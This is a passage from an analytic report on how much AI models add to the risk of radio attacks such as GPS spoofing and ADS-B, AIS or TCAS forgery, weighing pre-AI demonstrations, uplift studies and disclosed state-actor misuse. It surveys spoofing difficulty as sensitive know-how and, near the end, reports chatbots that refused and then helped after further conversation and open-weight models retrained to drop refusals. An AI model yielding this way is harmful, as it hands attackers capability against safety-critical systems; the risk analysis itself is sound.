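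Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people still want to attack once they are able to, and that defences do not improve enough to cancel the gain. If a premise is false, there may still be other reasons to expect more attacks. For example, even if ignorance stops hardly anyone, AI might raise the number who try.

### Success as a product

The argument treats each premise as simply true or false, but a requirement can also be partly met. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to set out the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and to allow for differences between novices and advanced groups. A simple way to do this for a radio attack is to give the attacker a probability of meeting each requirement and multiply:

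P(success) = P(*K*) × P(*E* | *K*) × P(*A* | *K*, *E*) × P(*D* | *K*, *E*, *A*)

Here *K* means that the attacker has the knowledge, *E* that they have the equipment, *A* that they have access (they are somewhere from which the signal can reach its target), and *D* that the signal has the intended effect despite the defences. The vertical bar means "given", so P(*E* | *K*) is the chance that someone with the knowledge also has the equipment. Murray and colleagues break software attacks into steps in the same way.

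The figures in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and are not estimates of any real attack.

| Case | Knowledge | Equipment | Access | Effect despite defences | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| With AI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| With perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| With AI and better defences | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

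In this example, AI makes an attack eight times as likely to succeed, but 49 attempts in 50 still fail. Even perfect knowledge cannot raise the chance of success above 2.5%, the product of the other three numbers. If better defences cut the chance of success by a factor of ten, an attacker with AI would succeed slightly less often than an attacker without AI does against the current defences.

The eightfold increase comes entirely from the knowledge factor, which rises from 0.1 to 0.8. It would be the same whether the other requirements were easy or nearly impossible to meet. A report that AI makes an attack eight times as likely to succeed therefore means little without the original chance of success.

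The bottleneck is the requirement that most limits an attack's chance of success. Doubling any of the four probabilities doubles that chance, so the bottleneck is the requirement with the lowest probability, which has the most room to rise. Without AI, knowledge and defences are both bottlenecks, at 0.1 each. Once AI has raised knowledge to 0.8, defences are the only bottleneck, and further improvements in AI would add little to the chance of success.

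Rodriguez and colleagues instead measure bottlenecks by resources, counting any phase that takes at least a tenth of an attack's estimated total, so an attack can have several. The two measures can give different results, because a step such as transmitting from a place the police watch may take few resources and still be likely to fail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer probabilities, partly because a resource-based model has to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit.

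### Four kinds of attacker

A military unit that jams satellite signals to protect a base from drones has trained operators, whose knowledge is close to 1, and already has transmitters and a place to use them. Its success depends mainly on how well the drones resist jamming. AI might increase throughput, perhaps by letting fewer specialists run more equipment, and it might help a poorly trained force more than a well-trained one.

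Someone who buys a ready-made jammer to hide from an employer's tracking relies on the manufacturer's knowledge of how to build one. When Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI helps with hacking, they did not re-estimate steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because that chance could rise by no more than about 18% in relative terms. Knowing how to use a finished jammer is probably such a step. Attacks can be common even when the knowledge needed to build the device is rare, because one skilled manufacturer can supply thousands of unskilled buyers.

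A ship's master who falsifies the ship's own position already has a transmitter on board, because the law requires one, and knows the equipment from the job. The main limit is whether anybody compares the broadcast with other evidence, as happened with the *Skipper*. Knowledge could later become more of a limit on falsifying identification numbers, as ships fit equipment that meets IMO's new rules against tampering with them.

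The three-premise argument describes an unskilled attacker with a grudge, such as a dismissed airport worker who wants to stop flights. This person clearly lacks knowledge and may have no colleague they can safely ask, so a model could make a large difference. It is less certain that knowledge is the bottleneck, because the worker would also need equipment and a place to transmit from, and would have to get past the receivers, crews and controllers who might notice. With the invented figures above, knowledge matters as much as defences, but if the real chance of getting past the defences were one in a thousand, AI would only slightly raise a tiny chance of success.

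Knowledge was probably not the bottleneck for the military unit, the jammer buyer or the ship's master, so the effect of AI depends heavily on how many people are like the dismissed worker.

### Where the model fails

The multiplication is valid for a fixed group of people, but AI may change the group. In the example, half of those with the knowledge also have the equipment. That half might be mostly engineers, who can afford it or already own it. People who learn from a chatbot may be less likely to own the equipment or be able to afford it.

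In a group of 100 would-be attackers, again with invented numbers, ten have the knowledge without AI, and five of those ten have the equipment. AI gives the knowledge to 70 more people, but only seven of them can get the equipment. Now 80 people have the knowledge and 12 of them have the equipment, so the equipment factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.15. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.6%, which is 2.4 times the original figure instead of eight times.

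The supposed maximum of 2.5% could also be too low. Someone who understands a task wastes less money on unsuitable equipment, so the knowledge AI provides may improve the later factors too. Defenders also respond to attacks, and some will use AI, so the last factor may fall while the others rise.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If every attempt had an independent 0.25% chance, 100 attempts would give about a 22% chance of at least one success. But someone who lacks the knowledge and equipment on the first attempt may well lack them on the hundredth. If knowledge and equipment never change and only access and effect vary, the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, however often the person tries. Throughput uplift therefore helps an unskilled person much less than the simple calculation suggests.

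The product also leaves out how many people try. Suppose 40 people a year each make one attempt. At a 0.25% chance of success, that gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. At 2%, it gives 0.8 a year. If news of the better odds raises the number of people to 120, it gives 2.4 a year, 24 times the original figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more people might try as success becomes likelier, but they did not model this.

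The number of people who try is also hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of completing each step. Some of this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far estimates of it can differ. Estimates for radio attacks would be based on even less evidence, because there is no count of the people who consider attacking a navigation system and decide against it.

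## How much expertise attacks required before AI models

The case for expecting AI to increase attacks rests on the assumption that lack of knowledge stops many would-be attackers. Researchers publicly deceived satellite navigation, ADS-B and AIS years before capable AI models were available, and their accounts are the best evidence of how much knowledge these attacks required.

"Knowledge" here means both written knowledge and practical skill. Written knowledge, such as a message format or the results of an experiment, is what someone can learn fairly quickly by reading. Practical skill is the ability to make a transmitter do what the text describes, and to work out what is wrong when it doesn't. This skill usually comes from practice or from someone who already has it.

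### Deceiving satellite navigation receivers

Engineers were writing papers about GPS spoofing in the 1990s, and in 2001 the US Department of Transportation warned that it threatened transport. In 2002, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory showed that a GPS receiver could be deceived with just commercial test equipment, whose manufacturer had already done the difficult part. Witnesses described this history to a U.S. House subcommittee in July 2012.

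One of them was Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin. He had begun building a more sophisticated spoofer as a graduate student, and his group first presented it at a conference in 2008. In an article for GPS World, the Texas researchers reported that it had worked against every civil receiver they tested in the laboratory. They ran those tests through cables or inside shielded enclosures, so the false signals reached nobody else. The tests did not show whether anyone could deceive a vehicle outdoors.

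Two field trials with permission partly answered that. In June 2012 the Department of Homeland Security let the group try to take over a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone was hovering at 50 feet when the false signals indicated that it was rising, and it dived to compensate. A safety pilot took over about 10 feet from the ground. The drone industry's trade association told the House subcommittee that success would be much harder in real conditions, because this drone had been low, stationary and poorly protected. Humphreys described the drone as a fairly sophisticated model of a kind police forces used. Either way, the trial showed that the researchers could briefly control one small aircraft whose position they knew.

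Humphreys also told the subcommittee that he knew of no spoofing trials against ships. His own group ran one the following June, by invitation, aboard the 213-foot yacht *White Rose of Drachs*. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) describes how the researchers, in international waters off Italy, led the ship onto a track hundreds of metres from the intended one. No alarm sounded, and the electronic chart showed a straight course while the ship was turning. But the researchers were on board with their equipment, so the trial did not show that an outsider could do the same from another vessel or from the shore. It also took place in open water, where an error of a few hundred metres matters much less than in a narrow channel.

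At the hearing, Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew the field well enough to build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year of dedicated work. He thought the task was probably beyond criminals and terrorists without advanced training, and called it "orders of magnitude harder" than building a jammer. The trade association stressed that his own team had needed four years. Humphreys's estimate was shorter because it was for people who could start from what his team had learned.

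The estimate soon went out of date. In 2015 a researcher elsewhere published free software for testing receivers that could also be used for spoofing. About two months later, a speaker at a hacker conference demonstrated a working spoofer that combined published code with her own. In *Script Kiddies*, Humphreys (2016) wrote that someone with no experience of GPS signal processing could now manage in months what had first taken "years and a team of PhDs". His conclusion that anyone could now do it goes too far, because the speaker, though new to GPS, could write software and still needed months. She had also deceived everyday receivers, which is easier than misleading an airliner's crew.

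FBI agents visited Humphreys four times in four years, most recently in August 2015, to ask whether his own code was safe. His papers were already public, so the agents were evidently worried that the code would help someone turn them into a working device. Code is a third form of knowledge because it lets people use a skill they do not have.

More recent papers describe spoofing as much less demanding. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) calls spoofing civilian drones' GPS "easy to perform" because receivers readily accept false signals, but it does not estimate how many people could produce one. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing sophistication of interference to cheap general-purpose radios.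 It discusses AI at length, but only as a way to detect and counter interference. It also reports results from Jammertest 2024, a field campaign in which companies and research institutes studied live jamming and spoofing. Events like this probably give more people practical experience of false signals than a few university laboratories could.

### Forging aircraft and ships

In 2011, Donald McCallie, a US Air Force major, classified possible attacks on ADS-B and estimated their difficulty. Demonstrations followed in the summer of 2012. In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, Costin and Francillon (2012) presented attacks that they called "easy and practically feasible" for a moderately sophisticated attacker. They had tested the attacks on their own receivers and on models sold to radio enthusiasts.

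Brad Haines, a Canadian computer consultant, and his partner Nick Foster independently produced signals for an aircraft that did not exist but never broadcast them, according to WGBH's *Could the New Air Traffic Control System Be Hacked* (2012). Neither pair had put a false aircraft in front of a working controller, and the FAA said its own checks would remove any false aircraft before a controller saw it. Foster wanted the agency to let outsiders test those checks. The FAA had not released the results of its own security tests, so the public could not judge who was right. After consulting experts on the system, an aviation writer concluded in Plane & Pilot's *No Ghosts in the Air* that injecting false aircraft into American air traffic control would be much harder than the conference talk had suggested.

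These demonstrations showed that a capable programmer with an interest in radio could make a convincing ADS-B message. Costin was a graduate student and Haines worked in computing, so neither was a beginner, but neither had a large laboratory or military training. Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2013), in *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol*, rated none of nine kinds of attack above "medium" complexity. They considered McCallie's estimates from two years earlier somewhat dated, because cheap software-defined radios had become more widespread. Strohmeier and his colleagues were specialists in wireless security, though, and a task they rated as medium could still be too hard for most people.

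In the best-known public study of AIS attacks, published in 2014, researchers from the security company Trend Micro and an independent colleague reported that AIS equipment accepted forged ships and false alerts in laboratory tests. They did not test whether a crew at sea would act on the false information. Levy and colleagues, whose review covers more than 300 publications, write that attackers with the right equipment can inject, alter or suppress AIS messages. They also call the messages "easily abused", but that phrase covers both forging messages by radio and a captain lying about his own ship, and forging takes far more skill.

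The aircraft collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was much harder to deceive. It monitors nearby aircraft independently of controllers on the ground and tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Researchers had described attacks on it for years, but Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) reported in *On a Collision Course* that every earlier attempt to carry one out had failed. They presented the first that worked. Their false signals made non-existent aircraft appear on the display and triggered instructions to avoid a collision. They did this on a certified aircraft test system, which is much closer to real equipment than a hobbyist's receiver, but they did not show how a crew in flight would respond. CISA (2025) released an advisory on TCAS the following January.

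The long run of failures is the clearest evidence that a described attack can be far from a working one. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016), by Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues, referred to the "relative ease" of attacks on TCAS, including the creation of false aircraft. Strohmeier and Lenders, two leading specialists who co-wrote that paper, helped to produce a working attack eight years later. Judgements of difficulty based on published descriptions may be just as wrong for other systems, and could overstate or understate the difficulty.

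### What pilots and controllers believed

For the 2016 paper, Strohmeier and colleagues also surveyed 242 people in aviation, about three quarters of them pilots or controllers. They asked how likely a malicious person was to inject false information into each system. More than 60% thought this likely or very likely for voice radio, where respondents had direct experience of intruders. Respondents considered it relatively unlikely for the other systems, although they rated ADS-B and GPS the most exposed of the digital ones.

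Many respondents misunderstood the systems they were judging. A majority believed that even the most common surveillance technologies authenticated their messages. Fewer than 20% of the pilots and controllers knew of ADS-B's weakness, and 60% of the controllers thought the transponder system used with radar had built-in security. About half of all respondents believed the same of GPS. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence that attacks were difficult. The respondents were also volunteers, some recruited through internet forums. Only ten were engineers, so the survey provides almost no information about the group that might have known best.

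The answers do show how slowly published findings spread. Four years after the ADS-B talks made the news, most of the people who relied on the system did not know that it accepted messages from any sender, and on average they rated their own knowledge of air traffic communications as above average for their field. Attackers would have more reason than pilots to look this up, so they may be better informed.

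Aviation professionals who knew about the demonstrations still disagreed about them, according to several surveys cited in *Safety vs. Security* (2019). In the same study, 30 airline pilots faced three kinds of wireless attack in a flight simulator. The experiment was a good way to learn how crews respond, but it could not show how hard the attacks would be to carry out against a real aircraft, because the researchers created them in the simulator.

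### The argument that the knowledge was already public

Sceptics who doubt that AI makes these attacks easier argue that a model trained on public text mostly repeats what a determined person could have read ten years ago. The message formats are open standards, researchers demonstrated GPS spoofing before 2010, and ADS-B attacks were in the news by 2012. Strohmeier and colleagues argued in 2016 that aviation could no longer assume only insiders knew enough to do serious harm, because outsiders could learn the rules from published specifications, forums and plane-spotting websites.

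The lack of known attacks supports the sceptics. Strohmeier and colleagues found few, if any, recorded incidents in which someone maliciously exploited communication technology to put an aircraft in distress. Humphreys estimated that more than 100 people could have built a GPS spoofer by 2013, and none of them is known to have used one against an unwilling target. But researchers could lose their careers by carrying out an attack, so their restraint is weak evidence of what someone with a grudge would do with the same ability.

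The main objection is that someone still has to find published knowledge, understand it and make it work, and almost everyone who did this publicly had relevant training. Humphreys had a doctorate and several graduate students. McCallie was studying cyberwarfare at an Air Force institute, and the team that first deceived TCAS included researchers from a university and a Swiss defence research centre. These demonstrators are not a random sample, because conferences favour people who can explain their work and amateurs who succeed illegally do not publish. But that selection does not explain the TCAS failures, because trained people who had the written knowledge and wanted the attack to work could not make it work for years.

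The sceptics can reply that the practical barrier had also fallen before AI arrived. When the software appeared in 2015, the time needed to build a GPS spoofer dropped from years for a team to months for one person. This was a rough test of whether ignorance holds attackers back. If many people had wanted to spoof aircraft and ships and lacked only the ability, some should have started soon afterwards. Yet no amateur spoofer has been identified in the major incidents. The widespread spoofing of airliners came eight years after the software and followed the wars.

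The experiment is crude. Months of work are still a lot for someone acting on a grudge, so the software may have removed the barrier only for skilled programmers. Short or failed attempts could also have escaped notice, especially before airlines and monitoring groups started looking for them. The evidence since 2015 therefore makes it unlikely that many competent programmers were waiting for an easier way to spoof aircraft. It is weaker evidence about people who cannot program, for whom an AI model would make the most difference.

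### Which kind of knowledge was scarce

Neither kind of expertise was scarce for jamming. The truck driver near Newark and the operator of the Denver transmitter both disrupted GPS by accident, so simple jamming does not require much expertise. Jamming well-protected military receivers requires more, but the people who attempt it are mostly military specialists.

Spoofing was well documented, but the practical skill it required was scarce, more so for some systems than others. Skill was the main obstacle to spoofing satellite navigation until about 2015, when published software began to replace some of it. Spoofing ADS-B required a competent programmer from the start. The 2014 study suggests that AIS was similar, though there is less public evidence about the skill involved. Specialists failed to spoof TCAS until 2024. These judgements cover only making a receiver accept a false signal. Misleading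 a crew or a controller may also require knowing how people in aviation and shipping verify their instrument readings, which the demonstrations barely tested.

An AI model that could only explain the published literature would have added little, because spoofers already had that literature. A model that could find the fault in a half-working system would have come closer to replacing the team of PhDs. How useful AI is to a would-be spoofer depends largely on how well it can find such faults.

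Making a false self-report requires neither research papers nor radio engineering, because entering a false destination is no harder than entering a true one. Forging an identity well enough to survive an inspection of the ship's papers takes more work, but it relies on fraud skills that smugglers had long before AIS existed.

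## What AI models add to radio knowledge and skill

AI models can explain a great deal about radio, but it is less clear how much they help people make a device work or find the fault when it doesn't. No published trial seems to have compared novices doing radio work with and without a model. The nearest evidence comes from lawful engineering tasks and from experiments in which people used AI to operate an unfamiliar robot or do laboratory biology. None of these tests involved ADS-B, AIS or false satellite signals, and their results do not measure the chance that an attack would succeed.

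### From correct answers to a working signal

*From Intent to Air* (Lei, Sha and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadioBench, which tests whether AI can turn a written request into a real radio transmission. It starts with 1,000 questions about protocols, signal processing, communication theory and hardware. In another 400 tasks, the AI must produce a particular Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal, and 200 harder ones add vague requests or tight physical limits. A signal task counted as solved only if an ordinary commercial receiver detected and decoded the transmission. The researchers chose Wi-Fi and Bluetooth because commercial receivers for them are widespread.

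The table gives the results for the questions and the 400 standard signal tasks.

| System | Questions answered correctly | Programs that ran | Signals a receiver decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model answering directly | 87% | 24% | 1% |
| General coding agents with engineering software | 86–87% | up to 41% | at most 2% |
| Purpose-built system of several agents | 97% | 88% | 79% |

The coding agents could run their programs, see the errors and try again. As a result, more of their programs ran, but they produced hardly any more signals that a receiver could decode.

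Lei and colleagues say the collapse happens because a good transmission needs a correct reading of the protocol, a correct signal and a correct hardware setup, and the chances of getting each right multiply. They add that the product can approach zero even when each stage looks competent. But three stages that each worked 80% of the time would together succeed 51% of the time. For the product to be 1%, at least one stage must have been failing badly, working no more than about 22% of the time.

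The middle column of the table suggests where the model fell short. Its programs ran in 24% of the tasks, but only about one in 24 of those programs produced a signal that the receiver could decode. A crash usually produces an error message, but a program that runs and transmits an unintelligible signal doesn't. Finding that kind of fault is a large part of practical skill in radio.

The purpose-built system succeeded 67% of the time on the harder tasks, while no other system exceeded 2%. It used several AI agents that divided the work, consulted reference material and checked the result before transmitting. Its success rate on standard tasks stayed between 77% and 80% with four different underlying models, but the rate fell to between 36% and 45% when the researchers removed any one of the system's three main parts. Most of the improvement therefore came from the engineering around the model,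 which was done by wireless specialists.

Five engineers with radio experience also attempted a sample of 20 tasks. The system was up to 28 times faster than the two who worked unaided and up to 7 times faster than the three who used an AI coding tool. These are the most favourable comparisons, and with so few people, one slow engineer can change the ratio considerably. The engineers could already do the job, so the comparison is evidence that AI can speed up the work, but it doesn't show whether a novice with the same coding tool could have produced a signal at all.

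Lei and colleagues designed both the test and the system that did best on it, so the system may suit these tasks unusually well. They also ran the coding agents on one Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, instead of the models that the agents' makers supply. The 2% figure may therefore be too low for the same agents with a stronger model.

### Calculation and design

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the calculations involved in running a mobile phone network. Its 3,392 problems include textbook exercises, requests to allocate capacity to a user, and decisions about a user who is moving. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 68% when it answered directly, and a system that could use tools scored about 85%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of tools, because many of the problems depend on signal data that only the system with tools could look up.

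Of GPT-4o's errors, 31% came from using the wrong formula, 28% from mistakes in going from one step to the next, 18% from arithmetic, and 23% from getting the units or order of magnitude wrong. Errors in units or magnitude can make a transmitter's calculated power wrong by a factor of 1,000. Tools nearly eliminated these errors. An experienced engineer would probably catch them too, because the answer looks absurd, but a novice would not know what a reasonable answer is.

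Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they built both the tool-using system and the test, and that the radio data come from a single university campus. About three quarters of the problems began as AI-assisted variations on a smaller set. Two agent systems built by other groups also beat direct answers on some of the tasks, so the benefit of an agent's workflow does not come only from the study's design. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o is an old model.

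Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt to Prototype*, gave a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a specification for an antenna that receives and amplifies satellite navigation signals. In about two hours the model designed the antenna and its amplifier, laid out the circuit board and prepared the files for a manufacturer. It operated the professional design programs itself, so the engineer never had to use them.

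The model also found faults in its own work. When a performance figure stuck at the limit of the specification, the model tested one suspected cause, ruled it out, and traced the problem to how it had been searching for the best design. Later it read in a component's data sheet that one of its choices exceeded a rated limit, and it redesigned that part without being told to. Finding and fixing such faults is closer to the skill that earlier researchers took years to acquire than answering questions is.

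But the fault-finding took place inside a simulator, which returned measurements within seconds or minutes. Somebody with a half-working device on a bench has to decide what to measure and may measure it badly. The antenna's reported performance is also all simulated, and the team had not yet built or tested it. Antenna simulation is a mature field, so the design may well work. In RadioBench, though, most of the coding agents' programs that ran failed only when a real receiver had to decode the signal, and the antenna has not been through a comparable test.

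The engineer also contributed a lot. He wrote a precise specification, required a component he knew from experience, and asked for a change midway. In his reviews he found places where the simulation had idealised the real board, and the model corrected them. The two hours don't include earlier sessions in which the model worked out how to operate two of the programs and wrote notes for later use. Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that the method needs an engineer who can judge whether intermediate results are plausible, and that only models released since early to mid-2026 can manage such long sessions reliably.

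### Unfamiliar machines

A robotics experiment is a better test of whether AI helps people use unfamiliar equipment. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them an expert in robotics, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Four worked with Claude and four without. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

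Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and the information online varied in accuracy. The unaided team believed a wrong claim, discarded the easiest method and got stuck until the organisers gave them a hint. Claude could tell good advice from bad, which saved hours even though all the advice was public. Once connected, the unaided team wrote its control program faster than the aided team did.

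The study had only one team on each side, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement. The hint narrowed the gap between the teams, but the participants' daily use of Claude probably widened it, since the unaided team found working without it disorienting. All eight participants used Claude every day. Anthropic, which sells Claude, acknowledges most of these limits.

In the follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands, while Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the aided team and 361 for the unaided one. The previous year's model could not do the tasks alone and got stuck at the same preliminary step as the unaided team.

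Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball, which requires watching where the ball rolls and continually correcting the robot's movements. People learned to do this by hand with a little practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers did manage to write a program for it.

AI models showed a similar weakness in flying drones. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs tested 15 models on the five parts of an indoor task in which a drone finds and follows a person. It compared their results with those its own staff had achieved using AI coding agents. The best model, Fable 5, matched the staff's results on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three parts on average. It failed at the fifth part, building an accurate map of the office. In a real flight, it steered the drone at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

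One weak part was enough to make the whole attempt fail, much as in RadioBench. Anthropic also notes that a system can fail an end-to-end test even when it is one improvement away from succeeding at everything. A score near zero is therefore not necessarily reassuring.

### Novices working with their hands

The largest trial of hands-on work found much less uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed 153 novices through eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they had goals but no instructions. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

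With nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, but its partial results lean towards AI. People with a model got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. An after-the-fact analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. These results best fit a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for those models and those people.

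AI had looked far more useful in computer-based tests. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to a model raised novices' accuracy on computer-based work from about 5% to over 17%. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, which appears to be the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, while accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.

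Some results from the laboratory trial help explain why the benefit shrank. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show careful manual work. The models often gave wrong details in one of the harder tasks, and the novices could not tell. Over the eight weeks, participants with a model came to think it less useful, while those without one grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

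Reporter Matt Smith had much the same experience working alone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), he describes trying to build an autonomous drone with four chatbots' help, to show how easily anyone could do it. The programming took about a day, but the physical assembly took months, and Smith eventually hired several experts because the chatbots could not detect when a wire was in the wrong place. On its first flight without a pilot, the drone followed its route but failed to control its height and crashed.

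Smith had no control group, so the story does not show how far a person with only a search engine would have got. It is consistent with the other evidence on where AI helps. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) also used AI only for software. The AI wrote the software for commanding a drone, while existing products supplied the basic program that keeps the aircraft level. The paper suggests AI might not yet be ready to write that program.

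### How far the comparison with radio holds

In both these experiments and radio work, a physical device can fail for reasons that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, and a model that sees only text has to guess at them. Good scores on questions overstated how much models helped in the biology laboratory and what they could do unaided in RadioBench. The same gap is likely elsewhere in radio, since it appeared in two fields with so little else in common.

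The size of the gap does not carry over to radio. AI may help more with radio than with biology, partly because feedback is faster. A mistake in biology may show only days later, while an engineer testing a radio link in a laboratory can learn in seconds whether a receiver decoded the signal. Quick feedback favours a model that can try many times. Modern radio also involves a lot of programming, which is what AI did best for Smith and for the robot teams. However, a robot dog is a finished product designed for people to connect to and control, and the volunteers could see whether it moved, so that result may overstate how much AI helps with radio.

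The studies also shared conditions that a person acting illegally would not have. The organisers provided the equipment, and participants lost nothing if they failed. The results are therefore evidence about only the knowledge factor in the earlier product of probabilities.

The other difficulty is that the biology trial and the first robot experiment used models from mid-2025. Within a year, a newer model was doing some of the robot tasks alone in a twentieth of the aided team's time. Nobody has repeated the biology trial at the same scale with 2026 models, so its modest result is good evidence about 2025 models but weaker evidence about current ones.

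### Why trained engineers may gain more

A trained engineer probably gets more out of a model than a novice does, because the engineer asks a precise question, recognises a wrong answer and knows what to check next. In the antenna study, a novice could not have provided the specification or the reviews. The paper on the biology trial gives the same explanation for why AI had helped trained scientists in other work but did little for the trial's volunteers.

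However, some evidence suggests that AI helps novices more than trained people, perhaps because a model can teach them basics that an engineer already knows. In the RAND hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices completed challenges 2.2 times as fast with AI, while technically trained participants were only 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and the figures cover only people who finished.

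The disagreement is partly about what to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of finishing some task from 2% to 6%, and an engineer's from 60% to 90%. The novice's chance triples, while the engineer's rises by half. But among 100 novices and 100 engineers, the model adds 30 successful engineers and only four successful novices. If 1,000 novices try instead, it adds 40 successful novices, more than the 30 engineers. An engineer who would have succeeded anyway gains only speed, which is what the RadioBench comparison measured.

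None of these studies gave radio tasks to people who program well but have never worked with radio. Such people can follow what a model writes and notice when a program misbehaves. They mainly lack specialist knowledge, which models have plenty of, so AI plausibly makes more difference to them than to complete beginners or radio engineers. It may not lead more of them to attack anything, since published software had already lowered the same barrier for this group in 2015 without any visible rush of amateurs.

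Full automation would make the distinction less important, and in the robot experiments AI went from a helpful assistant to a largely independent one in less than a year. The purpose-built system in RadioBench also worked autonomously on the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth tasks it was made for. There is good evidence that AI can supply the missing knowledge through explanations and code. The evidence that it can supply the practical skill of making hardware work is only partial. It is stronger for people with some training than for those with none, and it is growing quickly.

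### What disclosed misuse has shown

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, had asked AI models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft thought the questions might relate to the war in Ukraine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state affiliated threat actors*, published the same day, reported that the group mainly used the models to research public sources, with some help writing scripts.

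The group seems to have gained little. Microsoft saw it as exploring what a new technology could do, and neither company had observed any particularly novel attacks resulting from AI use. The group's questions were about satellite communication and radar, which are different systems from satellite navigation and ADS-B, and neither company suggests that it was trying to jam or spoof anything. Russia's armed forces also have their own radio specialists, so the model probably saved the group some reading at most.

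OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes a similar, later case involving accounts associated with Chinese state-linked hacking groups. Several of the users sought help with ordinary hacking tasks and also looked for public information about American satellite communications, including the locations of ground terminals. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the users capabilities or ideas they could not have got from public sources.

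That is a more lenient standard than uplift, because information can be available elsewhere and still be much quicker to get from a model. Almost everything a model knows about radio is public somewhere, yet the robot experiment showed that a model can save people hours by picking out the public advice that is correct. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in finding that its product added nothing, although it is one of the few organisations that could see the conversations.

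For the 2024 disclosures, Microsoft started from the known infrastructure of groups it was already tracking and shared the information with OpenAI. This works well for catching a military intelligence unit, but not an unknown person with a grudge and an ordinary account. The disclosures therefore mostly cover the actors who need AI least and provide hardly any evidence about the outsiders for whom a model would matter most.

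OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, including scammers and authoritarian governments. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that such actors typically combine AI with older tools and may use several companies' models at different stages of an operation. A single company may therefore see only a few harmless-looking questions from a larger project.

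### Refusals and downloadable models

The companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals slow people down. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of them needed three or more further messages. Microsoft reports that a model declined to write code for a Chinese state-linked group when the request appeared malicious. In Smith's case, all four chatbots hesitated and then helped. One later declined an openly worded request but provided most of what Smith wanted after further conversation.

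Deciding which requests an AI model should refuse is particularly difficult for radio, because most lawful requests are harmless and look it. Students, amateurs and engineers ask every day how receivers work and why a signal fails to decode. A model that refused all of these requests would greatly hinder legitimate users and withhold explanations they could find in textbooks. Refusing only openly malicious requests would hinder them less, but it would mainly stop people who state their intentions.

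A trial with ordinary public models may measure their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, as much as the models' ability. The biology trial used models with these classifiers switched off, so blocked answers cannot explain its modest result.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the companies' control further. The user can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and no company can cut off their access. The state-linked accounts in OpenAI's 2025 case had already asked for help setting up local models such as DeepSeek's, among other tasks.

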